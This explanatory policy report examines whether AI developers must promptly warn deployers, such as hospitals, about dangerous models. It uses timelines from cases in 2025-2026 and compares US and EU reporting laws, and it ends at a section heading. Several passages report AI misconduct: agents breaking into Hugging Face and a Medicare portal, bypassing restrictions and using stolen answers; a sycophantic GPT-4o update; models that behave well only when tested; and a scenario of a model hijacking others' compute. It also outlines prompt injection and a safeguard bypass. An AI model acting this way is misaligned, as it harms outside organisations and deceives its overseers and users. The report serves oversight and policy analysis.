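# Warning deployers when an AI model is found to be dangerous: time limits and what the notice must say

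## Who needs to be warned when an AI model turns out to be dangerous?

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training the most capable models is so expensive that few companies do it, and most hospitals, banks and public offices that use AI rely on a model somebody else made. A developer is a company that makes a model and supplies it to others (EU law uses the word "provider"). A deployer is an organisation that uses somebody else's model in its own product, service or work.

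Developers test their models before release, but the tests miss some problems. When a developer learns after release that a model is dangerous, deployers don't know until someone tells them, and meanwhile they keep serving the model to their users. One remedy would be to require developers to warn deployers within a fixed time, such as 72 hours. Whether this would help depends on which intermediaries stand between the developer and the people the model can harm, and on what each intermediary could do with a warning.

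### From the developer to the patient

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a developer offers a language model through a large cloud company, which runs the model in its data centres and resells access to it. A software company buys that access and builds a tool that drafts discharge letters and checks prescriptions. A hospital buys the tool, and its patients get the letters and the drugs. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins and Klyman, 2025) calls such networks of outsourced models, data and tools "AI supply chains" and argues that they lack the separable parts and spare capacity that would make failures easy to find, isolate and correct.

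The developer knows most about the model itself, including how it did in tests, and can alter the model, filter its answers or withdraw it. It knows far less about medicine. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, a 2025 paper, says that firms that adapt other companies' models exist because the original developers are unlikely to have the capacity or sector knowledge to do the adapting themselves. The developer may not even know that the hospital is using its model. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, note that a developer can identify its paying customers fairly easily, but that identifying the users of applications built on the model is harder and may require identity checks and data-sharing agreements.

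The cloud company knows how much computing each customer uses because it bills for it. According to O'Brien and colleagues, it may also be able to switch a model off entirely, as far as its contracts and technical permissions allow, but only the developer can make narrower changes, such as replacing the model with a limited version. Tracing an incident to one customer's use of one model may require more intrusive monitoring than cloud companies normally do. But a reseller has its own customer list, so it is an obvious choice to pass on a warning.

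The software company controls the tool, so it can change the instructions that the tool sends to the model, turn off a feature or switch to another model. But it cannot look inside the model. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives the example of a firm that has to explain its product's predictions but cannot probe the model as it would its own, so it must base its explanation on those its suppliers provide. The software company may also have changed the model by fine-tuning it (training it further on narrower data) or by scaffolding (surrounding it with software that gives it tools or divides its work into steps). Such changes can unintentionally weaken the original safety features, and the developer's warning may no longer quite match the model in the tool.

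When a hospital uses an AI tool to draft patient letters, only the hospital sees which patient a letter concerned and what happened next. It can stop using the tool or have a doctor check every output. The patient may see no sign that a model drafted the letter, and can do little except ask the hospital about it.

### What comes to light after release

A developer may find that its model has a dangerous capability that testing missed, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. Testing methods are new, the range of possible uses is very wide, and some harms appear only when a model interacts with other systems or with people determined to misuse it. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over. After release, outsiders can make a model more capable than it was when the developer tested it,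 by connecting it to new tools or finding better ways to prompt it.

Someone may also discover a way around a model's safeguards. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them. A hospital has reason to care about this even if it trusts its own staff, because its tool reads referral letters and other documents from outside.

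Developers revise models after release, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that small revisions carry risk if they do not go through the same assessment as the original. A hospital that uses the model over the internet may receive a revision without installing anything, and may notice only that its prescription check makes more mistakes than it did last month.

The case for warning deployers about stolen weights is less obvious, because the theft doesn't change how the hospital's tool works. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's controls. O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which the weights of one company's model leak, and people use the leaked model to devise prompt injections against a second company's more capable model faster than the second company can block them. The second company considers keeping its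 model available to trusted customers, but withdraws it from everyone because attackers could hack into those customers' accounts. The deployers who lose their service never had a contract with the company whose weights leaked.

In the United States, the FRONTIER Act bill published by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) defines "critical safety incident" to include theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Such a definition helps only if developers have a process for acting on what they find, and they may not have one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind's safety framework 10% on this point because the framework did not describe how a new risk found after release would trigger a fresh analysis of what could go wrong.

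### Report, notice and disclosure

Discussion of "incident reporting" often runs together three messages that have different readers.

A report is a filing to a public authority. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes systems through which companies, users and victims pass information to institutions that oversee AI products. Those institutions can use it to prevent repeat incidents, spot new risks or judge whether safety measures work. California's law SB 53 requires such reports. According to a summary by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer could meet both deadlines without warning the hospital or any other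 deployer.

A notice is a developer's warning to its deployers so that they can act. It has had much less attention than the report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out in detail who should receive safety information from developers: governments, other developers and independent experts. Deployers are not on the list. The paper's principle of reciprocity, under which a developer receives information only if it contributes some, was written for rival AI companies and does not help a deployer such as a hospital. The omission is understandable, since Kolt and colleagues wanted to improve regulation and safety practice across the industry, but a developer could follow their scheme fully and still leave its own customers uninformed.

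A disclosure goes to outside victims or to the public. Cybersecurity Dive reported that in 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. One of the companies OpenAI's models attacked was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Hugging Face needed to know because it was a victim, whether or not it also used the models. Disclosure has its own customs on timing. OpenAI declines to commit to strict publication timelines in its policy on flaws it finds in other organisations' software, and lists the vendor's permission among the circumstances in which it may go public.

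The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), proposed in August 2026 by an alliance of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco, would notify different groups in parallel. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents the scheme as a draft for comment. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would tell affected organisations as soon as possible, send the exchange a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate and follow with an update on repairs within 90. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a "credible [data] exposure".

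That familiar number does apply to notifying customers, but it concerns data that may have leaked. The events that Axios lists as reportable are mostly cases where an AI system has already entered someone's systems or breached confidential information, along with certain near misses. A hospital whose model has only been found to have weak safeguards is not clearly covered. OpenAI and Anthropic also do not belong to the alliance.

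### What a deployer can do with a warning

A developer that finds a fault in a hosted model can often act at once without telling anybody, by adding a filter or restoring an earlier version. Deployers still need to be warned promptly, because there are several useful steps that the developer cannot take.

The first is to switch to a fallback, the model or procedure that takes over when the dangerous model is restricted or withdrawn. O'Brien and colleagues mention earlier models, ordinary software and human operators as possibilities, and want developers and deployers to agree on fallbacks in advance wherever an interruption could do serious harm. A hospital that plans to go back to last year's version needs the developer to tell it whether that version might have the same fault. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a model hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power, and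 the company won't bring back any earlier model until it knows whether the older ones might do the same.

A hospital can also keep the tool and have a pharmacist check each prescription the model approves. This makes sense when the danger is confined to one task. Only the hospital knows which of its tasks rely on the model and how many staff it can spare.

Deployers also need a warning so that they can respond to harm already done. If an update three weeks ago made the model unreliable on drug doses, a filter installed today does not help the patients treated during those three weeks. The developer may have a record of prompts and answers, but it does not know the patients' names, and in most cases should not. The hospital's own logs connect answers to patients, doctors and treatments. If the developer gives the hospital the date of the faulty update, the hospital can search those logs, then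 recall and warn the affected patients.

Few organisations have rehearsed these warnings. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes current responses to AI incidents as "fragmented and sometimes improvised" and calls for separate standard playbooks for providers, deployers and regulators.

### Models that the developer cannot recall

The hospital's tool uses a hosted model, whose weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls. The software company sends requests to those servers. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. These open-weight models give a deployer independence and privacy, but a warning about them has to accomplish something different.

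The company that runs a hosted model can repair it for everyone at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update, and that nobody can withdraw all the existing copies. Download sites can remove a dangerous model, which deters casual users, but copies survive on private machines and other sites. As an example of the possible scale, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model for its customers can still shut down its own copy, so the host keeps some control that the developer has lost.

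When a hospital runs downloaded weights on its own computers, notifying it is the only remedy, because only the hospital can change its copy. This notice is also the least likely to arrive, since the developer has no customer list and the hospital may be using a variant that a third party has altered and renamed. Researchers are working on ways to tell which original model a variant descends from, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists several, including marks in the weights that survive modification. It also describes download platforms and deployers as the main places where use can still be monitored after the weights are released. In practice, a developer of open weights may have to warn deployers through a public notice that attackers can also read.

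Existing guidance sets low expectations for warning people about dangerous models. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from the Partnership on AI, advises developers of narrow-purpose open models to notify "partners" of significant incidents, but lists this among the practices that go beyond its suggested minimum.

### Deployment corrections

Much of the thinking about what to do after release goes back to O'Brien and colleagues, who applied the methods security teams use against computer intrusions to cases where testing has failed and a dangerous model is already in use. Their proposal covers only models to which someone upstream still controls access. It leaves out open-source models because restrictions on them would be largely unenforceable. The paper distinguishes five kinds of "deployment correction", or restriction on a model in use. Each would take a different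 form at the invented hospital.

| Kind of restriction | Examples | Likely effect on the hospital's tool |
|---|---|---|
| On users | Blocking some users, or keeping access only for an approved list | None if the software company is on the list; otherwise the tool stops |
| On frequency of access | A cap on prompts per hour | Delays and refused requests at busy times |
| On capabilities or features | Filters on answers; a limit on how much text the model can take in at once | Long patient records no longer fit |
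| On uses | A ban on high-stakes applications; no access to outside tools | The prescription check may become a forbidden use |
| Shutdown | Withdrawal from the market; destruction of the model | The tool stops unless there is a fallback |

The responses are graded because shutdown breaks customers' products and sends those customers to competitors, so a company with no milder option may wait too long to act. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many products depended on either. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once it is deeply integrated into other people's services.

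The work falls into four stages. In preparation, the developer considers what could go wrong, decides what would trigger a restriction and who may order it, and agrees on fallbacks with deployers. Monitoring and analysis means watching the model in use and separating real alarms from false ones. In execution, the developer imposes the restriction, alerts authorities and helps critical customers switch over. The last stage, recovery and follow-up, covers repairing the model, deciding whether to restore it and learning from the failure.

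In one of the paper's scenarios, a company raises the number of prompts that users may send per hour, which unexpectedly makes it practical to run the model as an agent that works through long tasks by itself. Journalists discover that political forces are using such agents to destabilise a small country's government, and that other agents are stealing trade secrets about computer chips. The company's security team reads the news, calls an emergency meeting and restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. The company alerts all customers by email and on the page where they manage their access, and personally contacts safety-critical customers who were not on the approved list to discuss fallbacks. It also notifies government agencies and industry partners, and keeps the limit in place for several months.

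In this story, deployers learn of a restriction after the company has imposed it. Elsewhere the paper is less clear about when they should be told. Its summary puts notifying customers under execution, while the detailed account puts it under recovery and follow-up, though it says developers should contact safety-critical customers "immediately" if a restriction is likely to break their tools. For a hospital, the difference could be days. O'Brien and colleagues set no deadline in hours for any of these messages, and they say it is unclear what notification the law should require of developers.

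## How quickly have AI companies told those affected?

O'Brien and colleagues used invented scenarios, but public dates from a few real cases in 2025 and 2026 show how long developers took. The total time has three parts: the detection delay, from the event until the developer discovers it; the notification delay, from discovery until the developer tells the people affected; and the remedy delay, from then until somebody removes the danger. A 72-hour rule counted from discovery limits only the notification delay.

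### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells its models, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way past some of the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive raised the finding with White House officials on 11 June.

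The government acted the next day. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government then called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down. The written order, which arrived at 5:21 pm, barred all foreign nationals from using either version, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

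The earliest customer notice with a public time went up on Anthropic's status page at 8:50 pm, about three and a half hours after the order. The copy kept by the outage tracker IsDown, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), contains only a headline and a link to the company's statement. The headline presented the suspension as complete, but the programmer and blogger Simon Willison still had access at 9:01 pm. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. He got his last answer just before 9:58 pm and an error at 9:59. A customer who read the notice as soon as it appeared would have had 69 minutes to prepare. That figure is based on one person's access, but Axios also puts the loss of service at about 10 pm.

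The notice appeared at 1:50 on Saturday morning, British time, and the model stopped at about three. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, quotes Al Carns, a British MP, as saying that British hospitals had been using Fable 5. If he was right, any hospital that relied on it had about an hour to find the affected tools and switch them to something else.

### What Anthropic's customers learned

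In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic named the two models, said that every customer would lose access to them and confirmed that its other models would keep working. It apologised, said it was trying to restore access and promised more details within 24 hours.

The statement named no replacement and gave no time for access to end. It also gave no date for access to return, which Anthropic probably did not know. Anthropic used most of it to defend Fable 5's safeguards and dispute the order, which is understandable in a public statement from a company that believed the government had made a mistake. But hospital staff would have had to read through that argument to find out what to do, and would have found very little. Anthropic recommended its older model Opus 4.8 as a replacement in the error message that Willison's script received,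 but a deployer's software would have received that advice only after Fable 5 had stopped working.

Companies further down the supply chain passed the news on to their customers. Amazon's cloud business did so apparently at 9:26 pm, according to the copy in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). It said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions, and that customers could keep using other models, including Opus 4.8, "in full confidence". GitHub (2026), which had offered Fable 5 in its coding assistant Copilot since the launch, added a note to its launch announcement listing Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 as still available. This gave Copilot customers a clearer list of alternatives than Anthropic's statement did.

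Opus 4.8 had increased errors for 12 minutes that evening, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). The errors began at 10:03 pm, four minutes after Willison lost access to Fable 5, according to IsDown's incident list (2026). Many customers switching models at once could have caused them, but Anthropic gave no cause, and Opus 4.8 had also produced errors earlier that week.

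It was also unclear whether the fallback shared the danger. Anthropic held that the bypass revealed nothing special about Fable 5, and in its later tests Opus 4.8 could identify the same software weaknesses. If the government was right that this ability was dangerous, moving to Opus 4.8 did not remove it, and if Anthropic was right, both models were safe. Customers had to choose a fallback while the two sides still disagreed about whether Fable 5 was dangerous.

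Switching to a safe fallback can still require work. The National Law Review advised companies to find every tool that called either model, including tools that reached it through another supplier, and to check whether their own rules, customer contracts or sector regulations required a review before switching. The fallback's data terms could also differ. GitHub had told Copilot customers that Anthropic would keep Fable 5 prompts and answers for up to 30 days, while Opus 4.8 ran there with no retention. A hospital with similar terms would have had to rely entirely on its own logs after the change.

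### The return

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a first group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, a little over 18 days after the shutdown. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft only that they would get access "as quickly as possible". A hospital whose software supplier bought from one of those clouds therefore couldn't rely on having access on 1 July.

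Fable 5 behaved somewhat differently when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and reported that it blocked the technique Amazon had found in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work. When it stops a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. A deployer that had tested its product on Fable 5 in June had good reason to test it again in July, because some answers would now come from Opus 4.8.

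The 30 June post comes closest, of the messages sent during this episode, to a warning about a model that customers could go on using. In it, Anthropic described the weakness, the repair and its side effects a day before most customers regained access. But by then Anthropic had fixed the fault, so deployers no longer needed to protect themselves against it. Anthropic also promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" when it identifies significant bypasses or patterns of misuse in future, but the post contains no similar promise to customers.

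### Breaches of outside organisations

Two other cases from 2026 have well-documented dates, but they harmed outside organisations rather than deployers. The cases are evidence of how fast OpenAI detected and disclosed misbehaviour by its agents, but not of how fast it warns the businesses that build on its models.

During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI concluded only on 20 July, four days after that disclosure, that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. By 22 July, two days later, Willison had published an article about OpenAI's role. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, notes that OpenAI also informed the European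 AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models in the EU.

After that breach, OpenAI reviewed records of earlier training and testing and found a case that nobody had noticed. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), one of its agents had opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Documents tabled in parliament, reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August and that the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at 2:42 am on 10 September.

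OpenAI emailed the agency 84 days after its agent first gained access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI was unaware of the breach for up to 55 of those days, then knew about it for at least 29 days without telling the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay after it learned of the breach to "validating and investigating the facts". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that links to OpenAI's own account, says the company wanted to give agencies a complete explanation but now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A staged notice, with a short warning first and the details later, would have avoided the choice between speed and completeness.

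The email was fairly useful. OpenAI described what its agent had reached, said it had no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But OpenAI sent it to an inbox where the public reports security flaws, which Services Australia checked once a day. Staff opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline at 6 pm that day, more than five and a half days after OpenAI wrote. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

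Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, criticised both the delay and the way OpenAI had made contact. He said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch". The minister responsible for public services admitted that her side could have managed the inbox better. A deadline for sending a message would not have shortened the time OpenAI's email went unread.

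OpenAI published a framework for reporting such behaviour on 16 September, six days after the email. Government staff quoted in the tabled documents understood from news coverage that OpenAI would publish cases ready for disclosure within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12. Cases that affect a third party, as the Australian one did, go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track". Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice of these cases "as soon as possible", which is not a fixed time limit.

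OpenAI had already faced the same criticism as in the Medicare case over another incident, in which its agents filled a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before confirming it. Without exact dates, the wiki case cannot go into a table of intervals.

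### The GPT-4o rollback

In an older case, OpenAI reversed its own update within days. It finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users excessively and tended to endorse their doubts, anger or impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that it recognised the problem by Sunday, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. The full rollback took about a day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the problem in a public post on the Sunday.

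Those dates compare well with the Medicare ones, but the problem was also much easier to find, because millions of people were talking to the model and many complained at once. A fault that appeared only in drug doses for children would produce far fewer complaints and might take weeks to recognise. OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update beforehand, because it expected the change to be subtle. People who noticed odd answers that weekend had not been told that the model had changed, and a business might have spent the time looking for a fault in its own software.

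### How much time would a 72-hour rule have saved?

These cases became public because a government intervened, a victim spoke up or many users noticed something wrong. When a developer finds a weakness in a hosted model, fixes it and tells nobody, there are no public dates to compare. The table therefore cannot show how long a typical deployer waits for a warning, or how often developers give no warning at all.

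| Case | Event to discovery | Discovery to telling those affected | Telling them to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | At most about 2 days from release to Amazon's warning | Roughly 1 to 3½ days from Amazon's warning; 3 hours 29 minutes from the government's order | 69 minutes to shutdown; a little over 18 days from shutdown to return |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Up to 55 days | At least 29 days | 5 days 15 hours until the agency took the portal offline |
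| Hugging Face, July 2026 | 7 to 9 days | OpenAI's role public within about 2 days; Hugging Face already knew of the breach | Not comparable: the attack was over |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | About 2 days | Same day, by public post | About 2 days to full rollback |

A 72-hour rule would have given Fable 5 customers little or no extra warning. If the 72 hours started with the government's order, Anthropic met the limit with almost three days to spare. If they started with Amazon's warning, the deadline would have fallen between the day of the shutdown and 14 June. Anthropic also considered the bypass minor, so it might have concluded that the rule did not apply. Customers lacked time to act between the notice and the shutdown. A limit on how late a warning can come does not guarantee that time, and a developer has little freedom to offer it when an order takes effect immediately.

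A deadline would not have sped up the GPT-4o case either, since OpenAI acknowledged the fault on the day it recognised it. It might have required OpenAI to contact businesses directly, which would have reached more of them than a post on social media.

In the Hugging Face case, the long delay came before OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible. It could not have told Hugging Face this before then, and a time limit starting on 20 July would not have shortened the preceding week. Better monitoring of its own tests might have helped OpenAI find out sooner.

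The rule would have made a large difference only in the Medicare case, and only if it had covered outsiders. If the time limit ran from 12 August, when OpenAI's security team recorded the incident, OpenAI would have had to write to Services Australia by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The agency could then have closed the weakness in its portal about a month sooner. If the time limit started only when OpenAI had finished checking the facts, most of that gain would disappear. Even with the earlier start, the message would have arrived 58 days after the breach, because OpenAI did not know about the breach for the first 55 days.

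## Must AI developers warn deployers under today's laws and contracts?

A deadline could have sped up OpenAI's email to Services Australia only if a law had required OpenAI to send it. The AI laws passed in 2025 and 2026 mostly require developers to notify governments. Some set a 72-hour limit, but no AI law, bill or code appears to give deployers the right to be warned about a dangerous model within 72 hours. The nearest European rule doesn't specify a number of hours and does not apply yet. Developers' standard contracts promise prompt warnings about leaked personal data, which is a different problem from a fault in the model.

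### Reports to American governments

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers must send ordinary reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the danger is imminent, they must instead alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, according to the unofficial copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The law does not define "deployer", and its reporting section names no recipient outside government.

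A deployer would learn little from a California incident report. The state's form must cover the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A hospital could not work out from those details which version of the model had the fault, or whether an older version would be safer. The hospital also can't request a copy, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. State officials may forward them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must also write a yearly summary that anonymises and combines the incidents.

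SB 53 requires developers to publish some information that deployers can use. Before or when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, a developer must post a transparency report that includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. If repairing a dangerous model changed it enough to count as substantially modified, deployers would get a new report with the repaired version, but they would have heard nothing while they were using the faulty one.

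New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also alert the police or a public safety agency within 24 hours. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed giving developers 15 days to notify the government, as California does, but legislators negotiated this down to 72 hours. They also secured a duty to report incidents that a developer reasonably believes have happened.

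The RAISE Act has one provision that might help deployers. It lets the new office add "reporting or publication requirements" by rule, including requirements about information after a critical safety incident. The office could perhaps use this power to make developers publish a warning that deployers can read.

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a similar law on 6 July 2026. Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, and to appropriate authorities within 24 hours when the danger is imminent. According to the National Law Review (2026), the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties begin in 2028. The article gives the later date for safety frameworks and independent audits but no separate date for incident reports, so the reporting duty probably begins on 1 January 2027.

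Neither the New York nor the Illinois law creates a private right of action, so a deployer such as a hospital could not sue a developer under either law for reporting late. Each state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

### Dangerous models that need no report

Even the governments will not hear about many dangerous models, because the three states define a critical safety incident narrowly. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three laws use the same definition and that three of its four categories require actual harm. Theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

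If a developer discovered that its model miscalculates drug doses for children, but nobody had yet been harmed, these laws would not require it to report the problem. Even if a child died, the developer might not have to report it. One reporting category covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Another covers deaths and injuries that follow a loss of control over the model, and a wrong dose in a routine prescription check is hard to describe as a loss of control.

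The remaining category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and it must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena apply these conditions to the Hugging Face breach and find each of them open to dispute. OpenAI's agents bypassed their restrictions and used stolen answers, which might be deception or just an attempt to finish the task by any available means. The test was meant to measure hacking skill, so OpenAI probably did not design it to provoke this deception. The last condition is the hardest to meet because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory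 reporting.

Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot know whether an incident meets such conditions until somebody has investigated it, and a report is meant to start that investigation. They would make model theft and loss of control reportable even if no harm resulted. If a full report would distract the developer from containing the danger, they would accept a simple notification first and the details later. They also want governments to be able to pass information to companies that might be vulnerable.

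That last proposal would help deployers, but it would reach them indirectly. A state emergency office doesn't have the developer's list of paying customers, so it would ordinarily have to ask the developer for their addresses. A government warning could still be useful when the developer refuses to send one or when it is unclear whose model is responsible.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would widen the definition. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Developers would have to report incidents to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours, including any loss of control of a model, even if it harmed no one. OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach, but the faulty children's doses would still fall outside the definition. A second bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would allow seven days.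 Neither bill has become law.

The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws on incident reporting, including those in California, New York and Illinois, while leaving states free to regulate deployers. If a state later required developers to warn deployers, a court might have to decide whether the warning was a form of incident reporting, which the state could no longer regulate, or a protection for businesses that use AI.

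### A right to notice in Colorado

As enacted, Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required the developer of a high-risk AI system to tell the attorney general and all known deployers about any known or reasonably foreseeable risk of "algorithmic discrimination". The developer had to do so without unreasonable delay, and no later than 90 days after it discovered the problem or received a credible report of one from a deployer.

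The duty covers only discrimination, so it might apply to a model that gave wrong doses mainly to patients of one ethnic group, but would not obviously apply to one that gave wrong doses to every child. Ninety days is also a long time to keep using a faulty prescription check. Still, the clause sensibly covers only "known" deployers, so a developer is not at fault for failing to write to a business it has never heard of. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 before any developer had to comply, so Colorado offers an example of how to draft such a duty but no evidence yet of how well one works.

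### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems contain a more general right to be told. Such systems include AI used to select job applicants and some AI in medical devices. The Act separates a model from a system built on it. In the earlier hospital example, the software company that made the prescription checker is the provider of the system. The developer of the underlying language model is only the provider of a model, unless it also sells the finished tool. The duties in Articles 20 and 73 therefore fall on the software company, which may be as unaware of the fault as the hospital.

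Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit drops to 10 days for a death, and to 2 days for a widespread breach of the rules or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Freshfields, a malfunction that leads to harm only indirectly can be a serious incident, so a wrong answer that a doctor relies on could count. But the harm must already have happened, and the report does not go to other deployers of the same system.

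Under Article 26(5), a hospital that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. In draft guidance put out for comment in September 2025, the European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. Such guidance does not bind the courts, but it would give the hospital a clear target.

Article 20 comes closest to a duty to warn deployers. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately repair, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers. "Immediately" applies only to the corrective action, so Article 20 sets no deadline for informing deployers. Under the draft guidance, a hospital would have about a day to warn its software supplier of a serious incident, but the supplier would have no fixed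 deadline for warning the other hospitals that use the same tool.

Article 20 also leaves some room for delay. It applies when a system does not comply with the Act, and a provider may need time to decide whether a newly discovered weakness counts as non-compliance. Many dangerous faults would, because the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. But the duty is to inform deployers about corrective action, so a provider that has not yet chosen a remedy could argue that it has nothing to tell them, even though a hospital would often prefer to hear about the fault before then.

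None of this helps deployers yet, because the EU has postponed the Act's high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems that EU product safety laws already cover, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article on the amending "Omnibus". Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* had reported that the European Parliament wanted these dates, and Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) notes that the amendment, the first major one to the Act, is now in force. If the prescription checker counts as a medical device, the hospital will probably wait until August 2028. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect before those rules apply.

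When the rules start, Article 25 may help the software company more than Article 20. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to set out in a written agreement what information and assistance the provider needs to comply. The software company could use that agreement to demand prompt warnings from the model's developer. But the article does not list a warning among the required terms or set a time limit for one, so any duty to warn would depend on what the developer is willing to sign.

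### Developers of general-purpose models

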